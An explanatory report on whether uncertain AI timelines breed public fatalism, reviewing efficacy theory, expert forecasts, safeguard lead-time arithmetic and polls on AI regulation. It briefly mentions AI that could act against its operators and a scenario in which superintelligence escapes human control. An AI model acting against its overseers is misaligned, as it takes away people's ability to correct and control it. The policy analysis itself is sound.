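# Fatalism, uncertain AI timelines and public support for AI safety policy

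## What would it mean to give up on AI safety because the timing is uncertain?

AI safety policy covers the laws, standards and agreements that governments and companies use to try to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Some of it deals with systems people already use, but much of the debate concerns systems nobody has built yet, which could do most human work or act against the wishes of the people running them. Nobody knows when those systems will arrive. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, such as matching people at most work, and serious forecasters give timelines ranging from a few years to several decades.

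There are two competing predictions about how the public responds to a danger whose timing is uncertain. One is that people will want safeguards sooner, because if the danger could arrive in three years or in thirty, it is reckless to plan for thirty. This is precaution, which means acting against a possible harm before anyone knows its size or date. The other is that people will eventually stop following the subject or decide that nothing can help, because the danger has no deadline, the experts can't agree, and something else is always more pressing. Everyday behavior supports both predictions. People insure their houses against fires that may never happen, but many of the same people have not written a will, even though only the date of their death is uncertain.

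### The terms

Economists use the word "risk" for uncertainty with known odds. An insurer covering ten thousand houses, for example, can estimate roughly how many will burn next year, but not which ones. Uncertainty is deep when experts agree neither on the odds nor on the model for calculating them. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement over how to value the possible outcomes. AI timelines are deeply uncertain because forecasters disagree both on the dates and on what to extrapolate from. So nobody can give the public a figure like the insurer's, and people have to interpret "we don't know" for themselves.

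Fatalism is the belief that an outcome will come whatever anyone does, so effort is wasted. Disengagement is the withdrawal of attention, support or effort from an issue. They often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Someone may stop reading about AI because it frightens them, so disengagement can happen while concern stays high. People may also disengage because something else, such as a new baby, takes up their time.

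Psychologists explain much of the gap between worrying and acting by efficacy, a person's sense that action is possible and worth the trouble. Self-efficacy is the belief that I can do what someone asks of me, as when a smoker thinks he could go a month without cigarettes. Response efficacy is the belief that an action or policy would work if someone carried it out, as when a driver expects a seat belt to save her in a crash. Collective efficacy is the belief that people acting together can change the outcome, as when tenants expect the landlord to fix the boiler if they all complain at once. A person can easily hold one of these beliefs without another, like a smoker who is certain that quitting would help his lungs but also certain that he will fail.

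Public policy also raises the question of who is supposed to act. Bostrom, Hayes and Crosman (2018), in *Efficacy, Action and Support for Reducing Climate Change Risks*, asked Americans how easy various climate measures would be, and separately what effect they would have, if taken by the respondent, a larger group or the government. The answers formed four scales. People distinguished ease from effect, and their own actions from those of groups and governments, which they tended to judge together. Other researchers have been less careful to separate ease from effect. *Increasing climate efficacy is not a surefire means to promoting climate commitment* (2021) gives the example of a survey item on whether there are "simple things that I can do that will have a meaningful effect". Someone who disagrees might mean that there is nothing simple they can do, or that the simple things they can do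 would have no meaningful effect.

### Three beliefs inside fatalism

Pollsters and journalists use the word "fatalism" for at least three beliefs. One is that powerful AI will come and do harm whatever anyone does. Another is that the available measures do not work, so a law or treaty would change little even if every government obeyed it. A third is that the people who could act will not, out of greed, rivalry or inertia.

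Strictly speaking, only people who believe the outcome is already settled are fatalists. People who doubt that the measures would work have low response efficacy, but they can still hope that someone will think of better ones. Doubting the people in charge is close to low external efficacy. Hart and Feldman (2016), in *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs*, use this political science term for doubt that elected officials respond to what the public wants.

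Senator Richard Blumenthal doubted that AI developers would pause, but he kept looking for rules to govern them. In 2023 and 2024 he chaired a series of US Senate hearings on AI, with titles like "Principles for Regulation" and "Legislating on Artificial Intelligence", which *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses. He said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the industry to a gold rush with no rules and few officers to enforce any. He also thought that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. But he did not argue that a pause would fail if developers stopped, or that disaster was inevitable.

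*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* puts Blumenthal's remark under the heading of inevitability, as grounds on which senators gave up on slowing the technology. That seems fair as far as a pause goes. But the paper puts testimony from William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia under the same heading. Dally told the senators that anyone can read the algorithms and send the software across the world at the press of a button. He was claiming that limits would not work however willing the government was, and evidence about enforcement could answer that claim. Such evidence would not help someone with Blumenthal's doubt, who would need to see companies or Congress behave differently.

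Pollsters blur the same distinctions. Ipsos' *Climate fatalism grips young people worldwide*, a survey of 20,000 people in 27 countries, presents the fifth of under-35s who think it is "too late to fix" climate change alongside a general lack of faith in politicians, though a person could hold either view without the other. The survey behind Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) asked Americans in February 2026 how much confidence they had in their government to regulate AI effectively. "None" might mean that officials will not try, that they will try and fail, or that no rule could work. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) reports a Fox News poll with the same ambiguity, in which 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to "properly regulate" the technology.

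This kind of distrust coexists with wanting something done. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which about 80% of US adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. At least about 47% must therefore have held both views (80 + 67 − 100). Disapproval is only a rough proxy for expecting no action, but these people have not concluded that there is no point in asking.

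### How uncertain timing could put people off

Suppose that uncertainty about dates does make some people give up. There are three routes by which it might.

Uncertain timing may make the danger feel far off. Psychological distance is how remote something feels in time, in space, socially or in likelihood, and according to construal level theory, people think about remote things more abstractly. Someone who hears that AI might match people at most work in five years or in forty can settle on forty, and may then still favour a law but feel no urgency about it. The effect depends largely on which end of the range people focus on, since those who settle on five years have a strong reason to want precautions.

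People may come to see AI safety measures as pointless. A statute that takes four years to pass would be too late if dangerous systems are three years away, and rules written today would cover the wrong machines if they are forty years away. Someone who believes both can dismiss any proposal without settling on a date. This reasoning is flawed because some measures, such as a duty to report accidents, would be useful on either schedule. It resembles a pattern described in research on fear messages, in which people who see a threat but no workable response try to manage their fear instead of the threat.

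Uncertain timing may instead make the warning less credible. Experts whose estimates differ by decades look as though they are guessing, and a forecaster who names a year and turns out to be wrong looks worse. People who conclude that the warning is hype are not fatalists, because they don't expect a catastrophe.

These routes should produce different survey results. Believing that the danger is distant should lower the priority people give to AI more than their approval of rules for it. Believing that action is pointless should reduce approval of particular measures among people who remain worried, while lost credibility should reduce the worry itself. A pollster who asks only one question about regulation will struggle to tell these effects apart or detect any change.

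### Support, salience and mobilisation

"Giving up" on AI safety could mean a fall in policy support, salience or mobilisation. Policy support means saying in a survey that one favours a measure. Salience is the priority people give an issue compared with others. Mobilisation is political action that takes time, effort or money, such as signing a petition, donating, protesting or voting on the issue.

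Support for AI regulation is high in the United States, but few Americans consider technology the country's most important problem. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In July, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. Of these, 28% named government and poor leadership, 12% named immigration, and less than half of one percent named the advancement of computers and technology.

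How important AI appears to voters depends on how the question is asked. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that the firm Blue Rose Research found AI mattered more to voters as an election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. This is consistent with Gallup's July list, where abortion and the environment got 1% each and guns less than half a percent, because an issue can outrank all of those and still be almost nobody's first answer.

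Support for a policy and its salience can change separately, because a person can favour fifty policies at once but rank only one first. Alex Kustov and James Dennison, political scientists writing for Good Authority (2024), point out that an economic crisis or a pandemic can temporarily draw voters' attention away from immigration. They cite their own research on attitudes to immigration after Covid-19, which found that people's preferences changed little but the issue mattered much less to them. If the same happened with AI, a poll asking whether people support regulation would not show that they cared less about it.

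Mobilisation is even less closely tied to public opinion. It may fall while salience holds steady, if people care as much as ever but decide that no official is listening. It may also rise without any change in majority opinion, because a few people have organised. According to Good Authority, majorities of Americans tell pollsters they favour gun control and legal immigration reform, but smaller groups who vote and donate on these issues keep defeating the bills. On climate change, Hart and Feldman put the share of Americans who had ever contacted an official to ask for action at about 10%.

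### What a survey can establish

A correlation is a tendency of two things to go together. The researchers behind *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, asked people to rate on seven-point scales how predictable the consequences of AI are and how far they agree that AI requires regulation. Suppose the people who find AI unpredictable turn out to want more regulation. Unpredictability may have made them cautious. Or they wanted regulation already and reached for a reason, or a general distrust of technology companies lies behind both answers. Statisticians can adjust for age, party and education, but only for what somebody measured. (The question also concerns consequences. A person might think the effects of AI entirely predictable and have no idea when they will arrive.)

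A sense of efficacy may follow from concern as well as lead to it. *Increasing climate efficacy is not a surefire means to promoting climate commitment* describes an experiment by Matthew Hornsey and colleagues in which more threatening climate messages raised people's belief in collective efficacy, perhaps because feeling in control is comforting. A correlation between efficacy and concern therefore doesn't show which came first, but correlations can still count against a theory. If people who think the timing is unknowable support safeguards just as strongly as everyone else, that would be some evidence against the idea that uncertainty undermines support.

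In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, then ask them all the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so any difference in their answers larger than chance would produce comes from the texts. Often the texts differ only in framing, meaning they present the same issue with a different emphasis, which may change how people judge it. To test the effect of timelines, one group might read that experts expect human-level AI by a given year, and another that experts disagree by decades.

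Hart and Feldman tested how messages about whether political action can work affect people's intentions to take it. They randomly divided 1,426 people into seven groups of just over 200. One group read nothing. The other six read an invented Associated Press story on the harms of climate change, in which only the headline and second paragraph differed, about 40% of the text. Each group's version made one of six claims: that ordinary people can take political action on the problem, or that most find it difficult; that the government responds to the public, or that it does not; that policies would help, or that they would not. Everyone then answered questions about their own efficacy and the political action they intended to take.

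Hart and Feldman compared each of six stories with a group that read nothing, on three kinds of efficacy, and only two of the 18 comparisons were statistically significant. At the usual 5% threshold, about one would be significant by chance even if the stories had no effect. Hart and Feldman also found that people with stronger efficacy beliefs intended to do more. That result is a correlation, because the experiment randomly assigned the stories people read but not their beliefs.

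Researchers usually report effects on policy support in percentage points. If 50% of people who read nothing favour a law and 54% of those who read a text do, the effect is four points. It is also an 8% increase, which sounds like more. Ipsos reports that younger people are 66% more fatalistic than older people on one climate question. If 12% of older people and 20% of younger people gave the fatalistic answer, the relative difference would be about that large, but the gap would be eight points.

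Studies need large groups to detect small effects. When opinion is split nearly evenly and each group has 200 people, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about plus or minus ten points, so a true effect of four points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Reducing the margin to four points takes about 1,200 people per group. A shift of a point or two, measured a minute after people read a text, may also disappear by the following week or never lead to a call to a senator.

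Opposite reactions can also cancel out in an average. If an uncertain timeline raises support for safeguards by five points among some readers and lowers it by five points among an equal number, the average effect is zero, even though each prediction is correct for some readers. Researchers can look for this by comparing, for example, readers who were already worried with readers who were not, but this requires even larger samples.

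## How uncertain are AI timelines, and is that a reason to act early?

Researchers testing how people react to an uncertain timeline have to choose which expert forecast to show them. Most current forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of the mental work people do. In spring 2026 a large panel of experts forecast AGI for around the middle of the century, while some of the best-known specialists expect it before 2030.

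### What experts expect

The mid-century date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Every month the institute questions a panel of more than 300 AI experts, 60 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public. Its demanding definition of AGI requires that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, a system on the market outperform a professional who is better than 90% of their colleagues. The system must do so on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

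The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047. Shortening this to "AGI by 2050" drops the assumption. After accounting for the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree before 2100, the chance by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and the date with even odds falls between 2050 and 2065. The 40% is rough because it multiplies medians from separate questions.

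The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives much earlier dates. The group is best known for AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which superintelligent AI leads to human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. One milestone the group forecasts is the Automated Coder, AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that they now thought the length of the software tasks AI can finish was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had previously assumed. The research organisation METR measures this length by how long the tasks take a person.

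In August the AI Futures Project (2026) again moved its forecast dates slightly earlier. A third forecaster's model there gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but the forecaster thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it. They are therefore poor support for fatalism, because they don't estimate how much later the AI would come if governments did intervene.

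Individual forecasters also change their minds a great deal. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) traces Kokotajlo's median for AGI from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022, then back out to December 2030 by January 2026. When the *AI 2027* scenario came out, the group considered 2027 the most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Several newspapers wrongly took his move to 2030 to mean that he had postponed a catastrophe he once expected in 2027. A forecast with a long tail of late dates can have a most likely year well before its median. Readers who confuse the two will see a missed prediction where there wasn't one, and may trust the forecaster less.

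Little of the disagreement between these forecasters and the panel is about definitions. Kokotajlo and Lifland define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is if anything a harder target than the panel's. In April they moved their median forecasts about a year and a half earlier, to roughly 2029 and 2033. Both dates are well over a decade before the panel's, so the two groups disagree about how fast AI is improving.

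Forecasts can also differ because of how the question is worded. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) cites a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers about human-level AI in two ways. The researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047, but that all occupations would be fully automatable only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap probably comes more from phrasing than from what the researchers know about AI. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the median in the previous year's survey, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

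Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and AI company leaders had slightly overestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows the same tendency. In the spring, its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This is some reason to think 2050 is too late for AGI, though the panel's definition of AGI covers more than software. In November, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive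 as soon as 2027.

### What the public expects

Fors Connolly and colleagues surveyed 1,026 Swedish adults between June and October 2024. Only 28.4% thought AI would ever lead to computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as humans. The paper's abstract says people expected this to take more than 20 years, but the paper's own figures don't support that. Of those who answered, about 13% expected it within ten years and only 5.4% chose "more than 20 years". So around four in five of the people who expected it at all expected it within 20 years.

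Slightly more of them, 33.9%, expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, and the most common date for that was "more than 20 years". People may have found this more likely than a robot that can do any job because "all types of jobs" includes roofing and midwifery, and they could imagine a brilliant machine that can do neither. Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that their wording made people more sceptical.

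Americans gave much earlier dates. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which asked 1,099 adults in mid-2023 how many years away several kinds of AI were. The median answer was two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. The questionnaire didn't define these terms, and the public evidently doesn't mean the same thing by AGI as forecasters do, since it expected AGI three years before human-level AI.

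The AIMS medians also leave out everyone who answered "never". The Swedish survey counted those answers, and most of its respondents gave them about AI that can do every job, so the two surveys look further apart than they are. If Fors Connolly and colleagues had left out the same people, their median date would have been 11 to 15 years away.

Many Americans gave early dates for advanced AI well before ChatGPT. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a 2019 report on American attitudes, covers a survey of 2,000 people about machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median respondent saw a 54% chance of this by 2028, and the median among people with computer science or engineering degrees was 50%. GovAI pooled the answers using the method from a 2016 survey of AI researchers and found even odds by 2026. The researchers had given 2061,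 though for a stricter milestone.

But the public doesn't always expect AI advances sooner than experts do. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the public's median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2037, against 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. The public also expects less harm. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked how likely AI is to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The public put the chance at 35%, the median expert at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%.

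Many people may have no settled date in mind for AI, so their answers depend on what the question makes them think of. If so, experimenters who show people a date, as at least one team has done, are partly giving them a belief they didn't have.

The Sentience Institute, which runs the AIMS survey, argues that if people expect AGI within five years, policymakers should expect more support for AI legislation. In the survey, 63% of respondents supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI, but this doesn't show that people with short timelines were more likely to support it. In Sweden, most people think such AI will never come, and Fors Connolly and colleagues worry that this could lead to too little investment in long-term safety.

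### Why uncertainty might favour acting early

In 2014 the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues argued in *Climatic Change* that uncertainty about future warming, which opponents of cutting greenhouse gas emissions often cite, is a reason to cut emissions more. Their main assumption is that damage grows faster than temperature, so the fourth degree of warming does more harm than the third.

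Suppose that damage equals the square of the warming. Three degrees for certain would do 9 units of damage. If two degrees and four degrees are equally likely, the average warming is still three, but the expected damage is (4 + 16) ÷ 2 = 10. If one degree and five degrees are equally likely, the expected damage is (1 + 25) ÷ 2 = 13. A bad surprise adds more damage than an equally large good surprise removes, so expected damage rises as the range widens. Lewandowsky and colleagues extended the argument to cases where experts disagree, as they do about AI.

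With AI, the uncertainty is about a date instead of a temperature. The argument still works if each lost year of preparation does more harm than the one before, so that going from four years' warning to two is worse than going from twenty to eighteen. That seems plausible, and some forecasts suggest it too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. But two scenarios aren't enough to show that each lost year does more harm than the last.

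Another problem is that preparation doesn't always build up smoothly. A licensing law is either in force or it isn't, and inspectors can't check a data centre with a half-finished device. If a safeguard gives no protection until it is complete, the chance that AI arrives before then is what matters, and a wider range of possible dates doesn't always raise that chance.

### How long a safeguard takes to build

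Two hypothetical forecasts, A and B, both give even odds that a dangerous kind of AI will arrive within ten years, but B is more uncertain and gives a higher chance of an early arrival.

| Chance that the AI arrives | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 0% | 5% | 50% |
| Forecast B | 8% | 25% | 50% |

Suppose a safeguard takes two years to build. If a government waits three years to start, it will have the safeguard in five years instead of two. Waiting raises the chance that the AI arrives before the safeguard is ready by 5 percentage points under A (5 − 0) and 17 under B (25 − 8). Delay therefore adds more than three times as much risk under B, the more uncertain forecast.

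If the safeguard takes five years to build, a government that waits five years to start will have it in ten. Waiting raises the chance that the AI arrives before the safeguard by 45 percentage points under A (50 − 5), but by only 25 under B (50 − 25). In this case, delay adds less risk under the more uncertain forecast, because B already gives a 25% chance that the AI will arrive before the safeguard is finished, even if work starts today.

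If F(t) is the chance that the AI arrives within t years, then waiting w years to start a safeguard that takes L years raises the chance that the AI arrives before the safeguard is ready by F(L + w) − F(L). Greater uncertainty about the date shifts probability from the middle of the forecast to its early and late ends. It therefore strengthens the case for starting early on quick safeguards, but can weaken it for slow ones.

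Uncertainty can't make waiting safer, however, because F never falls as t grows. Even under B, starting the five-year safeguard now halves the chance that a government lacks it when the AI arrives, from 50% to 25%. Uncertainty also makes it more valuable to speed up slow measures. Cutting the building time from five years to two lowers the risk by 5 percentage points under A and 17 under B. Governments could do this by drafting a law before a majority supports it, or by designing inspection equipment before there is a treaty.

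The same arithmetic works on real forecasts. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050 and, if one happens, a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these gives about a 16% chance of an event by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Finishing a safeguard in 2035 instead of 2031 would add about 15 percentage points to the chance that the event happens before the safeguard is ready. These figures are approximate because they again multiply medians, and no single safeguard would prevent every such event.

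Some safeguards may take much longer than five years. In a July interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median for the full automation of AI research. He also said that making a superhuman AI share human values would probably take more than a year, and that if only humans did the research, a decade probably wouldn't be enough. If those estimates are right, such a safeguard started today would probably come too late. So his group proposes a deal between the United States and China to hold off superintelligence until 2040. The group puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%. Governments may also be slow to use milder powers. The median expert on the panel gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU will have restricted the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

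The arithmetic leaves out the value of what a government might learn by waiting, which economists call the option value of delay. A rule written now for machines that arrive in 2045 may fit them badly, and a government that waits could write a better one. This is a good argument for delay if the uncertainty is likely to shrink soon. Kokotajlo and Lifland work from the same model and much the same data. Their median forecasts for AGI were 31 years apart in 2021 and three years apart in April 2025, but have since stopped converging. When a reader pointed this out in a comment on the August update from the AI Futures Project (2026), Lifland agreed that it was "somewhat concerning".

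Many AI researchers don't want to wait for agreement on timelines. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Some may favour this simply because they think the danger is close.

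## Do people who find AI unpredictable or feel powerless support regulation less?

Uncertainty about when AI will become dangerous can be a good reason to prepare early, but it may make people give up instead. If it does, we would expect people who find AI hard to predict to support regulation less than others, along with people who feel that nobody can control it. Surveys from 2023 to 2026 test both ideas only indirectly, because their questions are mostly about AI's effects, whether it will stay under control and whether governments can manage it, and rarely about when dangerous systems will arrive.

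### How many people want rules

Most Americans want stricter rules for AI, however pollsters word the question. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports whether people want more or less regulation, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports whether they think the government has done too much, too little or about the right amount.

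Other pollsters ask about the speed of AI development. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) both describe the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports answers to a similar question that included a "not sure" option. For Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pollsters asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slows AI down.

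Groups with a position on AI also run polls, including the AI Policy Institute (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026) and the Future of Life Institute (*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025).

| Poll | Who answered, and when | Main answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published 30 September 2026 | 86% support independent safety standards even if they slow AI, 9% oppose them |
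| AP and NORC, in Fortune | US adults, published 8 October 2026 | AI is developing too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Navigator Research | Americans, published 21 October 2026 | More regulation 66%, less 12% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 US adult citizens, 17 February to 20 March 2026 | Government has done too little 65%, about right 26%, too much 8% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, 17 to 23 February 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
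| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 US likely voters, 10 to 11 June 2026 | Mandatory standards 78%, no regulation 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | 73% want slow, heavily regulated development, 12% oppose strong regulation |

The AI Policy Institute wrote its own questions, put them to volunteers from commercial online panels and published the results itself. Its report lists no outside funder. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, names neither a polling firm nor a funder in its release. Both sources warrant a little caution, but their results are close to those of the universities and news organisations. The AI Policy Institute paid the polling firm YouGov to repeat some of its questions in 2023 and got similar answers.

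Wording affects how much support polls find. In the AI Policy Institute's polling, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question. The institute also found that 57% of voters preferred a local ban on data centres when the only alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% did when the alternative came with safety rules. Not every poll finds a large majority. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported in September that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast, well below the figures from Pew and AP-NORC. A single percentage is therefore a rough guide to what people want. Comparing how different groups answer the same question tells us more about who, if anyone, is giving up.

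### Do the most worried people give up?

The high average support in Quinnipiac's poll leaves little room for a hidden group of frightened people who have stopped believing that rules would help. Of the adults polled, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported the safety standards. Even if all of the remaining 14% were worried, at least four in five worried adults would still have supported the standards.

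In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 83% of people who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country over the next ten years thought the government had done too little to regulate it. That fell to 57% among those who expected equal amounts of good and bad, and 43% among those who expected a very positive impact. Only about 7% of the sample, or some 90 people, were in the most optimistic group, so its figure could easily be off by ten points, but a 40-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

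This is limited evidence against fatalism, because a fatalist could also answer "too little" and believe it is now too late. Questions about what should happen next are a better test. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what AI companies should do, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% chose to slow down. Someone who thought the outcome was settled would have little reason to pick either, except to express disapproval.

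Pessimism about AI has grown with no sign that support for regulation is falling. In April 2025, 44% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good, a figure cited in a Future of Life Institute release. By September 2026 it was 53%. The share who wanted more regulation in Navigator's polls rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026. The comparison is loose because the pollsters and periods differ. But if pessimism were making many people resigned, support for regulation should have fallen as pessimism spread.

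### People who find AI unpredictable

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* comes closest to addressing the question of uncertainty. It surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each of seven countries: Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Agreement that AI requires regulation averaged 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7, ranging from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

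People who found AI's consequences less predictable supported regulation slightly less. The correlation was −0.07, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse relationship. With 14,000 people, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation even this large, but the relationship is tiny. Someone who finds AI more unpredictable than about five in six people do would, on average, score only about 0.11 points lower on the seven-point scale of support for regulation than someone with a typical view. That figure is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of support, which measures how widely the answers spread (0.07 × 1.63). Differences in perceived unpredictability account for about half a percent of the variation in support.

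Even that half a percent might come from the way people fill in questionnaires. On the predictability question, 7 meant "very predictable", and on the regulation question it meant "strongly agree". People who clicked the same spot both times would seem either to find AI predictable and want regulation, or to find it unpredictable and not want regulation, which would push the correlation in the observed direction. About 39% of respondents failed an attention check, which asked them to ignore a question about their news sources and tick only radio and TikTok. The check was demanding, so many of those who failed were probably reading at least some of the questions. Differences between countries could also contribute, since the correlation pools all seven.

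The same respondents then took part in an experiment whose results look more like precaution. Each saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and picked their preferred one from each pair. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Because the researchers assigned these features at random, they could estimate each one's effect. Aiming for safety instead of innovation made people about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, roughly four times the effect of either of the other features.

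People who found AI unpredictable had a stronger preference for safety than people who found it predictable. The researchers registered this prediction before analysing the data, so the result is less likely to be a fluke. The finding suggests that people ask for more protection when they don't know what AI will do.

However, the experiment can't detect people who have given up. Respondents had to choose between two proposals, both for some kind of regulation. Someone who thought all rules were useless would still have had to pick one, and might well have picked the safer-sounding one. Respondents also rated each proposal separately, and low ratings for both would be a sign of resignation. But the researchers compared the two groups on their choices, not their ratings.

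The two findings are compatible if people who find AI unpredictable care more about safety but are a little less confident that regulation will provide it. Their lower trust in the national government may be a sign of this. The correlation between finding AI unpredictable and that trust was −0.25, much stronger than the correlation with support for regulation.

### People who doubt that government can regulate AI

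The American AIMS survey of 2023, whose respondents expected AGI within two years, included a fairly good measure of response efficacy, in this case the belief that AI laws would work. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 1,099 adults. Average support was 4.79 out of 7 for slowing AI down through public campaigns and government regulation, and 4.71 for banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI.

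Bullock and colleagues measured trust in government with three questions. One was about how far people trust governments as a part of AI systems, and the other two were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI development and to enforce the rules effectively. A person with a low score therefore mostly doubts that AI laws would work, so the measure can stand in for efficacy. They warn that it may capture perceived competence more than trust in general.

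At least in 2023, Americans on average distrusted governments but thought they could enforce AI rules effectively. Respondents' average trust in governments was 3.09, below the midpoint of 4, while their average agreement that governments can enforce such rules effectively was 4.79.

The combined score was almost uncorrelated with support for restrictions (−0.05 for slowdowns and −0.01 for bans, neither statistically significant). People who doubted that the government could regulate AI supported restrictions about as much as people who believed it could. If feeling powerless made people less supportive of regulation, these correlations should have been clearly positive.

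Yet Bullock and colleagues conclude that people with higher trust in government favour regulation. They used a regression to compare people who trust AI companies and AI equally and who see equal danger. Among them, those with more faith in government support restrictions more. This pattern doesn't appear in the raw data because people who trust government also tend to trust companies and AI, which lowers their support and cancels out what faith in government adds. Someone who trusts all three sees little need to slow AI down, while someone who trusts none of them would like to slow it down but doubts that anyone will do it properly.

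The effect is modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in the government score goes with about a quarter of a point more support for slowdowns on the seven-point scale (0.16 × 1.56), compared with about three-quarters of a point for the same increase in perceived risk (0.49 × 1.56). When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust, without the two about power, the relationship with slowdowns was half as strong. Belief that the government can regulate AI may therefore matter more than trust in it, as efficacy theory predicts.

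People who feel powerless do not support AI rules less, according to the raw correlations, which are the better guide to that question. The regression is closer to testing whether convincing people that a law would work would make them support it more. Convincing them might increase their support a little. But the regression may adjust for too much. If doubts about government are part of what makes AI seem dangerous, then comparing only people who see equal danger leaves out one of the ways doubt raises support.

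Trust in government in general seems to matter even less. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* measured confidence in the national government with a question that didn't mention AI. After adjusting for other differences, it found no significant relationship between this confidence and support for regulation across the seven countries. However, people who trusted their government had a stronger preference for rules made by governments over rules made by technology firms.

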